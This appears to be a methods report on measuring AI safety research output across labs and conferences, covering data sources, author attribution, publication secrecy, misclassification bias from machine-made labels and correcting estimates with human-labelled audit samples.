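OpenAlex, a free database of research papers and their authors' affiliations, is an obvious place to start. Strauss and colleagues searched it for work on generative AI by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected what Anthropic and OpenAI had posted on their own websites. They did not do this for Meta, whose output they probably undercount. One of OpenAI's best-known papers on RLHF, with about 13,000 citations, is in their data only as an early version with no citation count. With OpenAlex alone, Anthropic would have had zero safety papers in every year, and a Poisson regression with lab fixed effects would have dropped it.

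Conference proceedings are more complete for the work they cover. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. But some of the topics that safety funders care about most hardly appear at conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers it identified, only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control (limiting the harm a model could do if it worked against its developers). Much of this work comes out as preprints, workshop papers, company reports or forum posts, so a grant programme could succeed in increasing control research with almost no change in conference data.

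The preprint site arXiv fills part of this gap, but authors often post a paper there and later publish it at a conference, which creates duplicates. This is one reason Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out. Matching titles removes many of the duplicates but misses some, because titles change. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences, is missing the full text of 45 papers whose titles had changed significantly between versions.

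Acknowledgements can help link papers to grants. In the same count, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute, all philanthropic funders. But acknowledgements identify only the grants that led to a paper, so the team needs the funders' own records to include grants that produced none.

Patents are much less useful than they were for cars. Researchers point out in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article on AI start-ups, that AI companies often gain little by disclosing a method. One of them notes that Google patented parts of the design behind today's language models, but that nobody pays Google for it.

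### Linking each paper to an employer and a date

Researchers change jobs often. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If the team assigned papers to their authors' current employers, it would credit Anthropic with work done at DeepMind. The affiliation on the paper is a better guide, but it may name the new employer if an author moved before publication. Dated job histories can settle such cases.

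The team should also save one copy of its database and use it for the whole study, because data corrections can change a lab's recorded output between two downloads even if the lab published nothing new. For example, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes more accurate affiliation data in ETO's research database.

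Many papers have authors from several organisations. Strauss and colleagues credit each organisation with a fraction of the paper, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half. This reduces the five companies' total from 2,540 papers to 1,527, but changes the safety share of their output only from 15 to 17 per cent. The counting method matters more for individual labs. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 safety papers but led only 42.

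Dividing credit for each paper among its authors' labs suits a study of the whole field because the shares add up to one for each paper. Counting only the papers a lab led better reflects what the lab chose to study. A count of every paper with at least one author from the lab also rises when staff mentor outsiders, and that mentoring may be what a fellowship programme funds. A Poisson regression can handle fractional counts.

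The panel also needs a rule for authors with two employers. Strauss and colleagues assign such an author to one of their 11 organisations whenever they can, which favours those organisations over all others. Splitting credit equally between the two employers avoids this.

Each paper's date should be as close as possible to when the work was done. Researchers submit papers to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in the autumn and present them the following spring. If a rule took effect in January 2026, papers from the 2026 conference would look like a response to it even though researchers had finished them months earlier. Using the submission date, or the date of the first preprint if that is earlier, avoids this error. Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed version of a paper when they removed duplicates. That is harmless for counting papers over several years, but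 in a panel it would date the work too late.

### Past work and exposure

The stock of past work follows the same formula as in the car study, with a loss of 20 per cent a year. A lab that starts with no stock and publishes 2, 3 and 5 safety papers in successive years has stocks of 2, 4.6 and 8.7. AI methods may become outdated faster than engine designs, so the team should check that its results do not depend on the chosen rate. At a loss of 40 per cent a year, the lab's stock in the third year is 7.5.

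As in the car study, a lab's exposure has to be based on its research from before the policy. Suppose 30 per cent of a lab's earlier papers were on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and 10 per cent were on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model). If a funder raises its grants for interpretability by 50 per cent and for robustness by 20 per cent, the lab's exposure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 17 per cent.

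Very little AI safety work existed before the policies of interest. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found nine safety papers for 2019, and Silva, with a wider set of conferences, found 34 for 2020. These are too few papers to set weights for individual labs. The team could instead base the weights on the topics of all the AI papers a lab published, or on the countries where it had staff. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so for earlier years the team would have to use its founders' previous papers or leave it out.

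### How much safety research there is

Existing counts vary enormously because they use different definitions of safety research. ETO drew up its own definition, noting that the field has no widely accepted standard for what counts as safety research and that the leading research repositories have no single category for it.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* uses a broad definition that includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the notable clusters of work, and counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) selected 383 papers published up to November 2023. They searched mainly peer-reviewed work, screened 2,783 candidates and kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

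Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported older ETO data in which safety made up 5 per cent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 2 per cent of AI research worldwide. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they are now only of historical interest. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* gives 11,829 American safety articles, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

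| Source | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | Broad, including fairness | About 56,000 | Not given |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from 11 organisations, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias and privacy | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety, including robustness, without papers that also match ethics terms | 2,874 | 2.8% |
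| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Similar to Silva's rule | 2,328 | 4.2% |

Strauss and colleagues report the highest safety share, partly because they count only generative AI papers in the total and include bias and privacy in safety. Their table is easy to misread because the row for "all generative AI" leaves out the safety papers, so the total of 9,439 is the sum of that row and the safety row.

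Silva finds nearly the same share of safety papers as Roytburg and Miller, but the two counts include largely different papers. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, and only 27 per cent met the narrower rule for safety. Another 31 per cent were classified as work on reliability and explanation, and 32 per cent as general machine learning. A grant programme for robustness could therefore raise Roytburg and Miller's count without changing Silva's.

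Measured growth also depends on the rule for counting safety papers. American safety articles in ETO's data grew by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024. Silva's count grew 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, and jumped from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Any policy introduced around the end of 2023 will coincide with that jump, even if it had no effect.

The team must also decide how far to look beyond well-known safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that 5 of its 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in safety, compared with only 150 of 954 from 2026. The list is incomplete, but a panel limited to such organisations would miss most of the field's recent growth.

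### When a lab changes what it publishes

All these counts miss research that labs don't publish. Suppose a lab completes 20 safety studies and 180 capabilities studies in a year, and publishes half of the safety work and a tenth of the capabilities work. The public sees 10 safety papers and 18 capabilities papers, so safety appears to be 36 per cent of the lab's research when it is really 10 per cent.

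In general, the published ratio of safety to capabilities work is the true ratio multiplied by p_S / p_C, where p_S and p_C are the fractions of its safety and capabilities work that the lab publishes. Here the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The next table starts from the same lab and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, where both the research and the publishing change.

| | Safety studies done | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | True safety share | Published safety share |
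|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 18 | 10% | 36% |
| Lab publishes 80% of its safety work | 20 | 16 | 18 | 10% | 47% |
| Lab publishes 5% of its capabilities work | 20 | 10 | 9 | 10% | 53% |
| Lab does 50% more safety work but publishes a third of it | 30 | 10 | 18 | 14% | 36% |

A disclosure rule could produce the pattern in the second row, and an evaluator who counted papers would report a 60 per cent rise in safety research. In the last row, the lab does much more safety work, but the evaluator finds no effect.

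Secrecy biases the estimates less if it is constant over time. A lab that always publishes half of its safety work has half as many safety papers each year as it would if it published everything. Its fixed effect absorbs this difference, so the estimated elasticity is correct. The published safety share is still misleading. If the lab at the starting point did 10 per cent more safety work, its true safety share would rise by 0.9 percentage points and its published share by 2.2.

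Publishing habits have changed, however. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI papers. Nolan adds that work exposing weaknesses in products had become harder to publish. In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The team therefore can't assume secrecy affects only capabilities papers.

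Researchers need more than one year of data after a change in publication policy to distinguish an embargo from a decision never to publish. If a lab that finishes ten papers a month starts delaying all of them by six months, it publishes 60 papers in the first year instead of 120, then returns to 120 a year. If it instead withholds half of its papers for good, it publishes 60 every year.

The wider evidence suggests that companies are publishing less, but doesn't prove it. Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. But three of the six universities also published noticeably less, which company secrecy can't explain, though gaps in OpenAlex or a change in the words authors use might. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to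 over 11 per cent in 2020, then fell by 14 per cent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. But both shares would also fall if companies published as much as before and universities published more.

Some companies hardly publish at all. According to the article by 许, John Ioannidis, who researches how science works, led a study of 317 AI companies that had reached a valuation of over $1 billion. More than half of the companies had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, and eight of them had led five or more papers or preprints. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer.

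Company websites have the opposite problem, because they mix research with publicity. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used titles to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Anthropic's safety share trended clearly downward. The page's author suggests that Anthropic may have done as much safety research as before while the staff behind products such as its coding tool posted more. A DeepMind paper and an OpenAI blog post also represent very different amounts of work.

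Labs can also influence what outsiders publish. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications out of concern for trade secrets. A panel that includes evaluation groups should therefore record which of them work under agreements that give labs such control, and when those agreements began.

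### Counting staff instead

Staff numbers are a useful check on paper counts because a lab's publication policy does not directly change them. Zeki Data, the company behind Nolan's figures, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. Since 2022 their number has grown by about 27 per cent a year at DeepMind, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. At Anthropic's rate, a lab's research staff grows more than sixfold in two years. If its safety papers only tripled in that time, safety papers per researcher would fall by about half. That could be because the lab had shifted away from safety or because it was publishing less of its work.

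Staff data show the amount of research a lab does better than its subject. Many of the people in Zeki's data have titles such as "member of technical staff", which could mean safety or capabilities work. Zeki also classifies people by expertise, and found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the previous year but 15.6 per cent of those who joined. A team could try to identify safety specialists in the same way, using past papers and job descriptions. Public profiles miss some people, and may miss more at a secretive lab.

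How a lab divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work would show its priorities more directly, since experiments on large models are expensive. But labs do not appear to publish this information.

### Papers that AI helps to write

Paper counts measure effort only if the number of papers per unit of work stays fairly stable. AI systems that write code, run experiments and draft text raise that number. This is a serious problem for a funder who wants to know whether researchers moved into safety, but less of one for a funder who wants more safety knowledge, as long as the extra papers are as useful as the earlier ones.

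If AI raised output equally everywhere, the year effects in the regression would absorb the change. But labs may adopt AI tools at different times and use them to different degrees, so a paper may take less effort at some labs than at others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an assessment of the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. To adjust a whole panel, the team would need comparable assessments of every lab, repeated over time.

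Suppose two labs each have ten safety researchers who together write ten papers a year. One lab adopts AI tools that raise its output to 14 papers, the same year a new rule takes effect for that lab alone. A difference-in-differences estimate would attribute the four extra papers to the rule, although nobody moved into safety work.

Comparing safety with capabilities papers within the same lab and year removes AI's effect on paper counts if AI helps both kinds of work equally. But AI may help capabilities research more, because that research often has a clear score to improve, which makes it easier to hand to an AI system. If AI doubled a lab's capabilities papers but raised its safety papers by only 20 per cent, the ratio of safety to capabilities papers would fall by 40 per cent with no change in how staff spent their time.

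Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are poor evidence for correcting the counts. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and criticised its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Records of how many people worked on each project, and for how long, would be better evidence, but a team would need the labs' cooperation to get them.

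## How wrong labels distort the estimate

Silva's collection alone has nearly 70,000 papers, too many for specialists to read, so a keyword search or a language model has to do most of the labelling. It will miss some safety papers and mislabel some other papers as safety. A larger panel narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias these errors cause.

### Errors that stay constant

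Let p be the true share of papers that are about safety. The hit rate s is the share of true safety papers that the method marks as safety, and the false-positive rate f is the share of other papers that it wrongly marks. The measured share is then:

m = s · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (s − f) · p

If 20 of 1,000 papers are about safety, a labelling method with a hit rate of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent finds 17 of them and wrongly adds about 10 of the other 980. It therefore labels about 27 papers as safety research, which puts the share at 2.7 per cent instead of the true 2 per cent, and more than a third of the labelled papers are not about safety.

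Bad labels can still produce a realistic total. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for diagnosis codes in medical records. If a quarter of the patients are ill, a code that catches 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people gives exactly the right total, because the missed cases equal the false ones.

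If s and f stay the same, a rise of one percentage point in the true safety share raises the measured share by s − f, here 0.84 points. The 15 per cent misses and 1 per cent false positives together remove 16 per cent of the effect. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, credit Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) with the general result that effects shrink in proportion to the sum of the two error rates.

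An elasticity shrinks by more, because false positives also inflate the base from which the team calculates the percentage change:

measured elasticity = true elasticity × (s − f)p / [f + (s − f)p]

With a true safety share of 2 per cent, a true elasticity of 1 appears as:

| | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 85% | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Hit rate 60% | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

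To measure a percentage change in the share of safety papers, a method that misses 40 per cent of them but almost never marks a wrong one is much better than a method that finds 85 per cent and wrongly marks 1 in 100 other papers. Missed papers lower the measured share by the same proportion before and after a policy, so they don't affect the percentage change. False positives make the change look smaller because they add papers that don't respond to the policy. When only about 2 per cent of papers are about safety, even a small fraction of the other 98 per cent is large by comparison. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* likewise found, in simulations of animal disease, that avoiding false positives mattered more than catching every case.

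Because safety papers are rare, a labelling method can also look more accurate in tests than it is in use. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, show that the proportion of flagged cases that are real depends on how common the condition is and on the ratio s/f. With the rates above, if half the papers in a test set are about safety, 99 per cent of those the classifier marks as safety papers will be correctly labelled, compared with only 63 per cent in the real collection.

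The bias differs between labs for the same reason. With s at 85 per cent and f at 1 per cent, a true elasticity of 1 appears as 0.89 at a lab where 10 per cent of papers are about safety, and as 0.30 at a lab where 0.5 per cent are. The team might conclude that labs that publish a larger share of safety papers respond three times as strongly to funding, when all labs respond equally. The measured elasticity will also rise as safety's share of the field grows, even if labs' behaviour does not change.

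Wrong labels distort the equation for capabilities papers much less. If 70 per cent of papers are capabilities work, a true elasticity of 1 appears as 0.92 even with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A programme that raises the capabilities share by a tenth would therefore seem to raise it by 9 per cent, while one that raises the safety share by a tenth would seem to raise it by only 6 per cent, even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Someone comparing the two could wrongly conclude that safety research is harder to influence.

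Counts bring another problem. The measured number of safety papers mixes true safety papers with wrongly marked ones, so its elasticity is a weighted average:

measured β_S = π · β_S + (1 − π) · β_O

Here π is the proportion of marked papers that are truly about safety (63 per cent in the example), and β_O is the response of all other papers. If cheaper computing power raises other research by 10 per cent and leaves safety research unchanged, the measured safety count still rises by 3.7 per cent. Constant errors can therefore create an effect on the safety count where none exists, though they can't do so for the safety share.

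### Errors that move with the policy

Suppose that a grant programme leaves the true safety share at 2 per cent everywhere, but researchers at the funded labs begin to mention safety in papers about other things, so the false-positive rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent at those labs only. Their measured share rises from 2.68 to 3.17 per cent, and a difference-in-differences study would report that the grants raised safety research by 18 per cent. At a lab with 1,000 papers, five extra wrong labels would produce this result.

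The hit rate can also change, though this matters less. If authors at funded labs describe their real safety work more clearly and the hit rate rises from 85 to 95 per cent, the measured share rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Both kinds of change can also hide a real effect. If the true share rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent but the hit rate falls from 85 to 70 per cent because authors avoid the usual words, the measured share hardly changes.

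The false-positive rate f can change even when the classifier and authors' habits stay the same, because f is an average over kinds of paper with different error rates. Suppose a study's rule puts RLHF outside safety, but its classifier wrongly labels 16 per cent of RLHF papers as safety, compared with 0.2 per cent of other non-safety papers. At a lab with 50 RLHF papers among 980 non-safety papers, f is about 1 per cent. If the lab doubles its RLHF papers and its non-safety total stays the same, f rises to 1.8 per cent. A policy that speeds up chatbot releases, and so increases RLHF work, could therefore appear to increase safety research.

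Correcting for errors on the assumption that they are constant can make the estimate worse. In the grant programme example, a team that used the old error rates everywhere would turn the false 18 per cent into a false 29 per cent. Meyer and Mittag found the same problem in real data when they compared survey answers about food stamps, an American welfare benefit, with administrative records. Whenever errors were related to people's characteristics, the methods that assumed no such relationship increased the bias.

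The choice of language model also affects the estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that even leading models disagree about labels, and that each makes its own pattern of errors. Two teams that run the same regression on the same papers can therefore get different estimates if they label the papers with different models.

### Dropping the words and keeping the topic

The best recent evidence on how researchers change their wording under pressure comes from economics. In early 2025, news organisations published lists of words that American federal agencies were using to screen research grants, including "women", "diversity", "pollution" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tested whether economists then avoided these words, using 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually post working papers before peer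 review, so the dates are close to when the papers were written.

The study compares American universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with those that get less. Because economists also write about private "equity" and statistical "bias", a language model checked whether each flagged word in an abstract referred to gender, race or the environment. About 12 per cent of papers had such a word. After 2024 this share fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others (standard error 1.2).

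This result depends on how the researchers measured wording and exposure. A plain search for any flagged word, whatever its meaning, showed no relative change. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classified them by their university before 2025, the fall was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

A fall in flagged words could mean less research on these topics or the same research in different words. To tell which had happened, the economists also asked the language model whether each abstract discussed gender, race or the environment, without giving it the list. The table shows the relative change at the more dependent universities, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

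| | Flagged word | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender or race | −1.8 (1.1) | −1.0 (1.2) |
| Environment | −1.0 (0.6) | −0.1 (1.0) |

The environment row looks like relabelling, a change in how authors describe their work without a change in the work. Flagged environmental words appeared in about 2.5 per cent of papers at these universities, so a fall of one point is a drop of roughly 40 per cent. Counting environmental research by those words would have shown that drop, although the amount of research on the topic barely changed. The list was also a poor label for environmental research before 2025, when only 25 per cent of papers on the environment used a flagged word in that sense, compared with 85 per cent of papers on gender or race.

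The evidence for relabelling is suggestive at best. The estimate for the environmental topic is too imprecise to rule out a fall of two points. From 2025 onwards, only 44 papers from the more dependent universities used a flagged word about the environment. The topic fell by 2.8 points compared with British papers (standard error 1.5), but it fell by nearly as much at the less dependent American universities, so federal dependence doesn't explain that decline.

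Some of the overall response may also have been a real change of subject. About half of the 2.7-point fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, although neither half was statistically significant on its own. A paper that kept its question but dropped every flagged word would also count toward this decline.

Safety grants would encourage authors to use the funder's terms, so labels based on those terms are the easiest for a grant programme to distort. Labels from a language model that reads the abstract to identify its topic are harder to distort, but authors can reframe abstracts too. It is harder to change what the experiments test just to suit a grant.

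### Errors in records of past work

The errors discussed so far are in the outcome. Some explanatory variables also depend on labels, because they measure the stocks of past safety and capabilities papers or exposure based on those stocks.

Suppose a team compares researchers who have worked on safety before with those who have not. The groups it sees are mixtures, because some "safety" researchers are there by mistake and some real ones are in the other group. If the errors are otherwise random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by:

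1 − (share of the safety group that doesn't belong there) − (share of the other group that belongs in the safety group)

With the error rates used above and 2 per cent of researchers having a safety background, this is 1 − 0.366 − 0.003 = 0.63. If former safety researchers really write one more safety paper a year than others, the data will show a gap of 0.63 papers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces the formula to work by Aigner in 1973.

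Farahat also shows that missed cases can cause most of the bias if they are unusual. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat compared the pay of the two groups. The measured pay gap was 0.086 log points, or about 9 per cent, but the corrected gap was 0.14 log points. The model rarely marked an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8 per cent more than similar remote jobs that it caught, because better-paid jobs had longer descriptions that often mentioned remote work only once, near the end. Removing the missed cases eliminated the bias, while removing the false positives made no difference.

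A classifier of AI papers could fail in the same way if it overlooks safety experiments deep in long technical reports and the labs that write such reports respond differently to funding. The usual check would not reveal this problem, because it only involves reading a sample of the papers marked as safety research to see how many were marked correctly.

Errors in a lab's stock of past safety papers normally make path dependence look weaker than it is. If the errors are random and their variance is half that of the true stock, a true coefficient of 0.3 appears as 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Lab fixed effects can make this worse, because they remove lasting differences between labs but leave the errors in. Suppose lasting differences account for 80 per cent of the variance in true stocks, and random yearly errors add another 10 per cent to that variance. The estimate is then 91 per cent of the true coefficient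 without fixed effects, or 1 / (1 + 0.1), and 67 per cent with them, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1).

But labelling errors often persist. If a lab starts a series of RLHF papers in 2023 and the classifier keeps marking them as safety, the 2023 papers inflate the lab's past stock and the 2024 papers inflate its current output. The lab then seems to do more safety work because it did safety work before. Goldstein and colleagues discuss a related problem in medical data, which they call dependent misclassification. In a simple linear regression, the estimate is:

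estimated β = [β · Var(K) + Cov(u, v)] / [Var(K) + Var(v)]

K is the true stock, v is the error in the measured stock and u is the error in current output. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. If Var(K) = 1, Var(v) = 0.5 and Cov(u, v) = 0.3, a true coefficient of 0.3 is estimated as 0.4, and a true coefficient of zero (no path dependence) is estimated as 0.2. A fixed effect absorbs errors that are the same every year, but not those that begin or grow during the study.

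*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) shows that putting some treated units in the wrong group can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In a hypothetical study, each recorded grantee gains two safety papers a year. Half of the labs recorded as unfunded also received a grant, and each of these gains six papers, while the other half gain none. The comparison group therefore gains three papers on average, and grants appear to reduce safety research by one paper per lab.

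### Conclusions that depend on the rule

In simulations of labelling protests, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found that an incomplete written definition biased the estimates even as the language model's own error rate approached zero.

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring artificial intelligence* how much a definition can matter. They identified AI patents among US patents granted from 1990 to 2019 using four methods: keywords, citations to AI research, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) method that combines keywords with technology codes, and a US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) machine-learning classifier.

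| Rule | AI patents | Growth in the 2010s compared with the 2000s | Share with public support, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | Faster | 33% |
| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | Slower | 52% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | Faster | 28% |
| USPTO | 595,047 | Slower | 22% |

About 732,000 patents met at least one of the four rules, but only 1.37 per cent of them met all four. A policy introduced around 2010 would seem to precede an acceleration under two rules and a slowdown under the other two. Depending on the rule, public money supported either about a fifth or about half of AI inventions. That share rose from 39 per cent in the 1990s to 52 per cent under the citation rule but stayed almost flat under the WIPO rule.

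Some findings held under every rule. IBM and Microsoft were the two largest corporate owners of AI patents in all four sets, and patenting did not become clearly more concentrated in a few firms. A team studying AI safety can make the same check by reporting its estimate under several defensible rules chosen in advance.

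## Correcting estimates that rest on machine-made labels

A research team that can't read 70,000 papers can still read 1,000 chosen at random and label them carefully. This audit sample shows how often the machine was wrong in each part of the data, so the team can remove the effect of those errors from its estimate. Economists have known the value of such samples for decades. Language models have now made labeling errors such a common problem that they were the subject of the 2026 Methods Lectures at the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Estimation and Inference with AI-Generated Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026).

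Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained annotators had already sorted by policy topic. They had language models assign the topics again. They then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for only 250 bills in each. Regressions of the machine's topics on variables such as the sponsor's party were often badly biased, and their 95 per cent intervals often missed the estimate based on human labels. After correction with the 250 human labels, the estimates were close to unbiased and the intervals had roughly the right coverage, whichever model and prompt produced the labels. An audit of 125 bills gave similar results.

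A study of AI safety will usually need more than that. With 20 policy topics, the average topic covers 5 per cent of bills, and safety papers can be rarer. A difference-in-differences study also needs a separate correction for each of its four groups.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

Suppose the team is comparing labs that received safety grants with labs that did not, before and after the grants began. It divides the papers into these four groups, then splits each group into papers the machine marked as safety and papers it did not. It draws a random sample from each of the eight cells and records every paper's chance of selection.

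Every paper needs some chance of being selected for the audit. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), the review that accompanies the lectures, warns against the common practice of checking only texts that contain certain keywords. Such an audit provides no information about the machine's errors in the other texts.

The labellers work from a written rule with examples of borderline cases. They should not know the machine's label, or whether a paper comes from a funded lab, so the team removes names, affiliations, dates and acknowledgements. The team also shuffles the papers from all eight cells together, because if the labellers read the early papers first and became stricter as they went, safety research would appear to decline. Two people label each paper independently, and a third settles disagreements.

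If the team also wants human labels for training the classifier or choosing a prompt, it should use separate papers for that. A classifier tends to do better on papers used to train it, so an error rate measured on those papers would be too low.

### Adding the gap between people and machine

In a simple random audit, the correction for one group is:

corrected share = machine's share + average of (human label − machine label)

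Each paper is labelled 1 if it is about safety and 0 otherwise. The corrected share of safety papers is the machine's share across all papers minus the average gap between machine and human labels in the audited papers. If the machine labels 10 per cent of papers as safety and its labels are on average 0.02 higher than the human ones, the corrected share is 8 per cent. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method from machine learning.

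When some papers are more likely to enter the audit than others, each gap needs a weight. The corrected value for an audited paper j is:

Y(j) = M(j) + [H(j) − M(j)] / π(j)

M is the machine label, H is the human label and π is the paper's chance of selection for the audit. For a paper outside the audit, Y is the machine label. The average of Y over all papers is the corrected share, and the team can use Y as the outcome in an ordinary regression. Design-based supervised learning uses this weighted form and also lets researchers train their own classifier. Ludwig and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure for a simple random audit. The team regresses the machine label on treatment, regresses the machine's error on treatment in the audit sample, and subtracts the second coefficient from the first.

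Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, show that these methods are special cases of an older theory of missing data, with the human label treated as missing for most papers. The theory requires no assumptions about how the machine works, but the human labels must be correct, and each paper's chance of being selected for human labeling must be known and above zero. Under these conditions, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

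### A difference-in-differences example

The invented example below has 5,000 papers in each group. The team audits 1,000 papers, 100 marked and 150 unmarked from each group.

| | Funded labs: before | Funded labs: after | Other labs: before | Other labs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as safety by the machine | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) | 500 (10%) | 600 (12%) |
| Audited marked papers that are safety | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
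| Audited unmarked papers that are safety | 2 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
| Corrected safety share | 9.2% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 10.8% |

For the funded labs before the grants, 80 per cent of the 500 marked papers gives 400 safety papers. The audit found two missed papers among 150 unmarked ones, which implies 60 among all 4,500. The estimated total is 460, or 9.2 per cent of the 5,000 papers. The weighted formula, which counts each wrongly marked paper in the audit as −4 and each missed one as 30, gives the same result.

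Based on the machine's labels, the estimated effect of the grants on the safety share is (20 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 8 percentage points. The corrected shares give only 3.3 points. Much of the apparent effect came from wrong labels on the funded labs' papers, where the false-positive rate rose from 2 to 8 per cent, as it might if authors began to mention safety in papers about other things. Correcting all four groups' shares with the funded labs' earlier error rates would have given 9.4 points.

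The standard error has to include the uncertainty of the audit. For each group, the variance of the corrected share is:

V = m² · c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − m)² · q(1 − q)/n₀ + (c − q)² · m(1 − m)/N

Here m is the share of papers the machine marks as safety, c is the proportion of audited marked papers that are about safety, and q is the same proportion for audited unmarked papers. The audit contains n₁ marked and n₀ unmarked papers, and the group has N papers. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.9 to 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. Without the correction, the interval would have run from 6.1 to 9.9 points, and the effect would have seemed large and certain.

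More than half of the corrected variance comes from the unmarked papers. The audit found only two safety papers among them in each group, and a third at the funded labs after the grants would have raised the estimate by half a point. With so few, the usual interval is only approximate. If the audit had found none in a group, the formula would set the rate of missed safety papers there to zero, although a rate of up to about 2 per cent would still be plausible. Exact methods for small counts handle this better.

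The calculation also treats papers as independent, but papers from the same lab tend to change together. The team can account for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole labs at random, with their audited papers, and redoes the correction each time. This will usually widen the interval further.

Carlson and Dell found that intervals widened similarly in real data when they corrected a well-known index of economic policy uncertainty, which measures how many newspaper articles discuss the subject. The uncorrected index was somewhat too low in many years, and its intervals were much too narrow. After correction, a neural network that was 81.5 per cent accurate gave narrower intervals than a keyword method that was 65.3 per cent accurate.

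### Reading more of the papers marked as safety

In the example, marked papers make up 40 per cent of the audit but only 10 to 20 per cent of each group. With the same underlying error rates, other ways of using 1,000 human labels would have given wider intervals:

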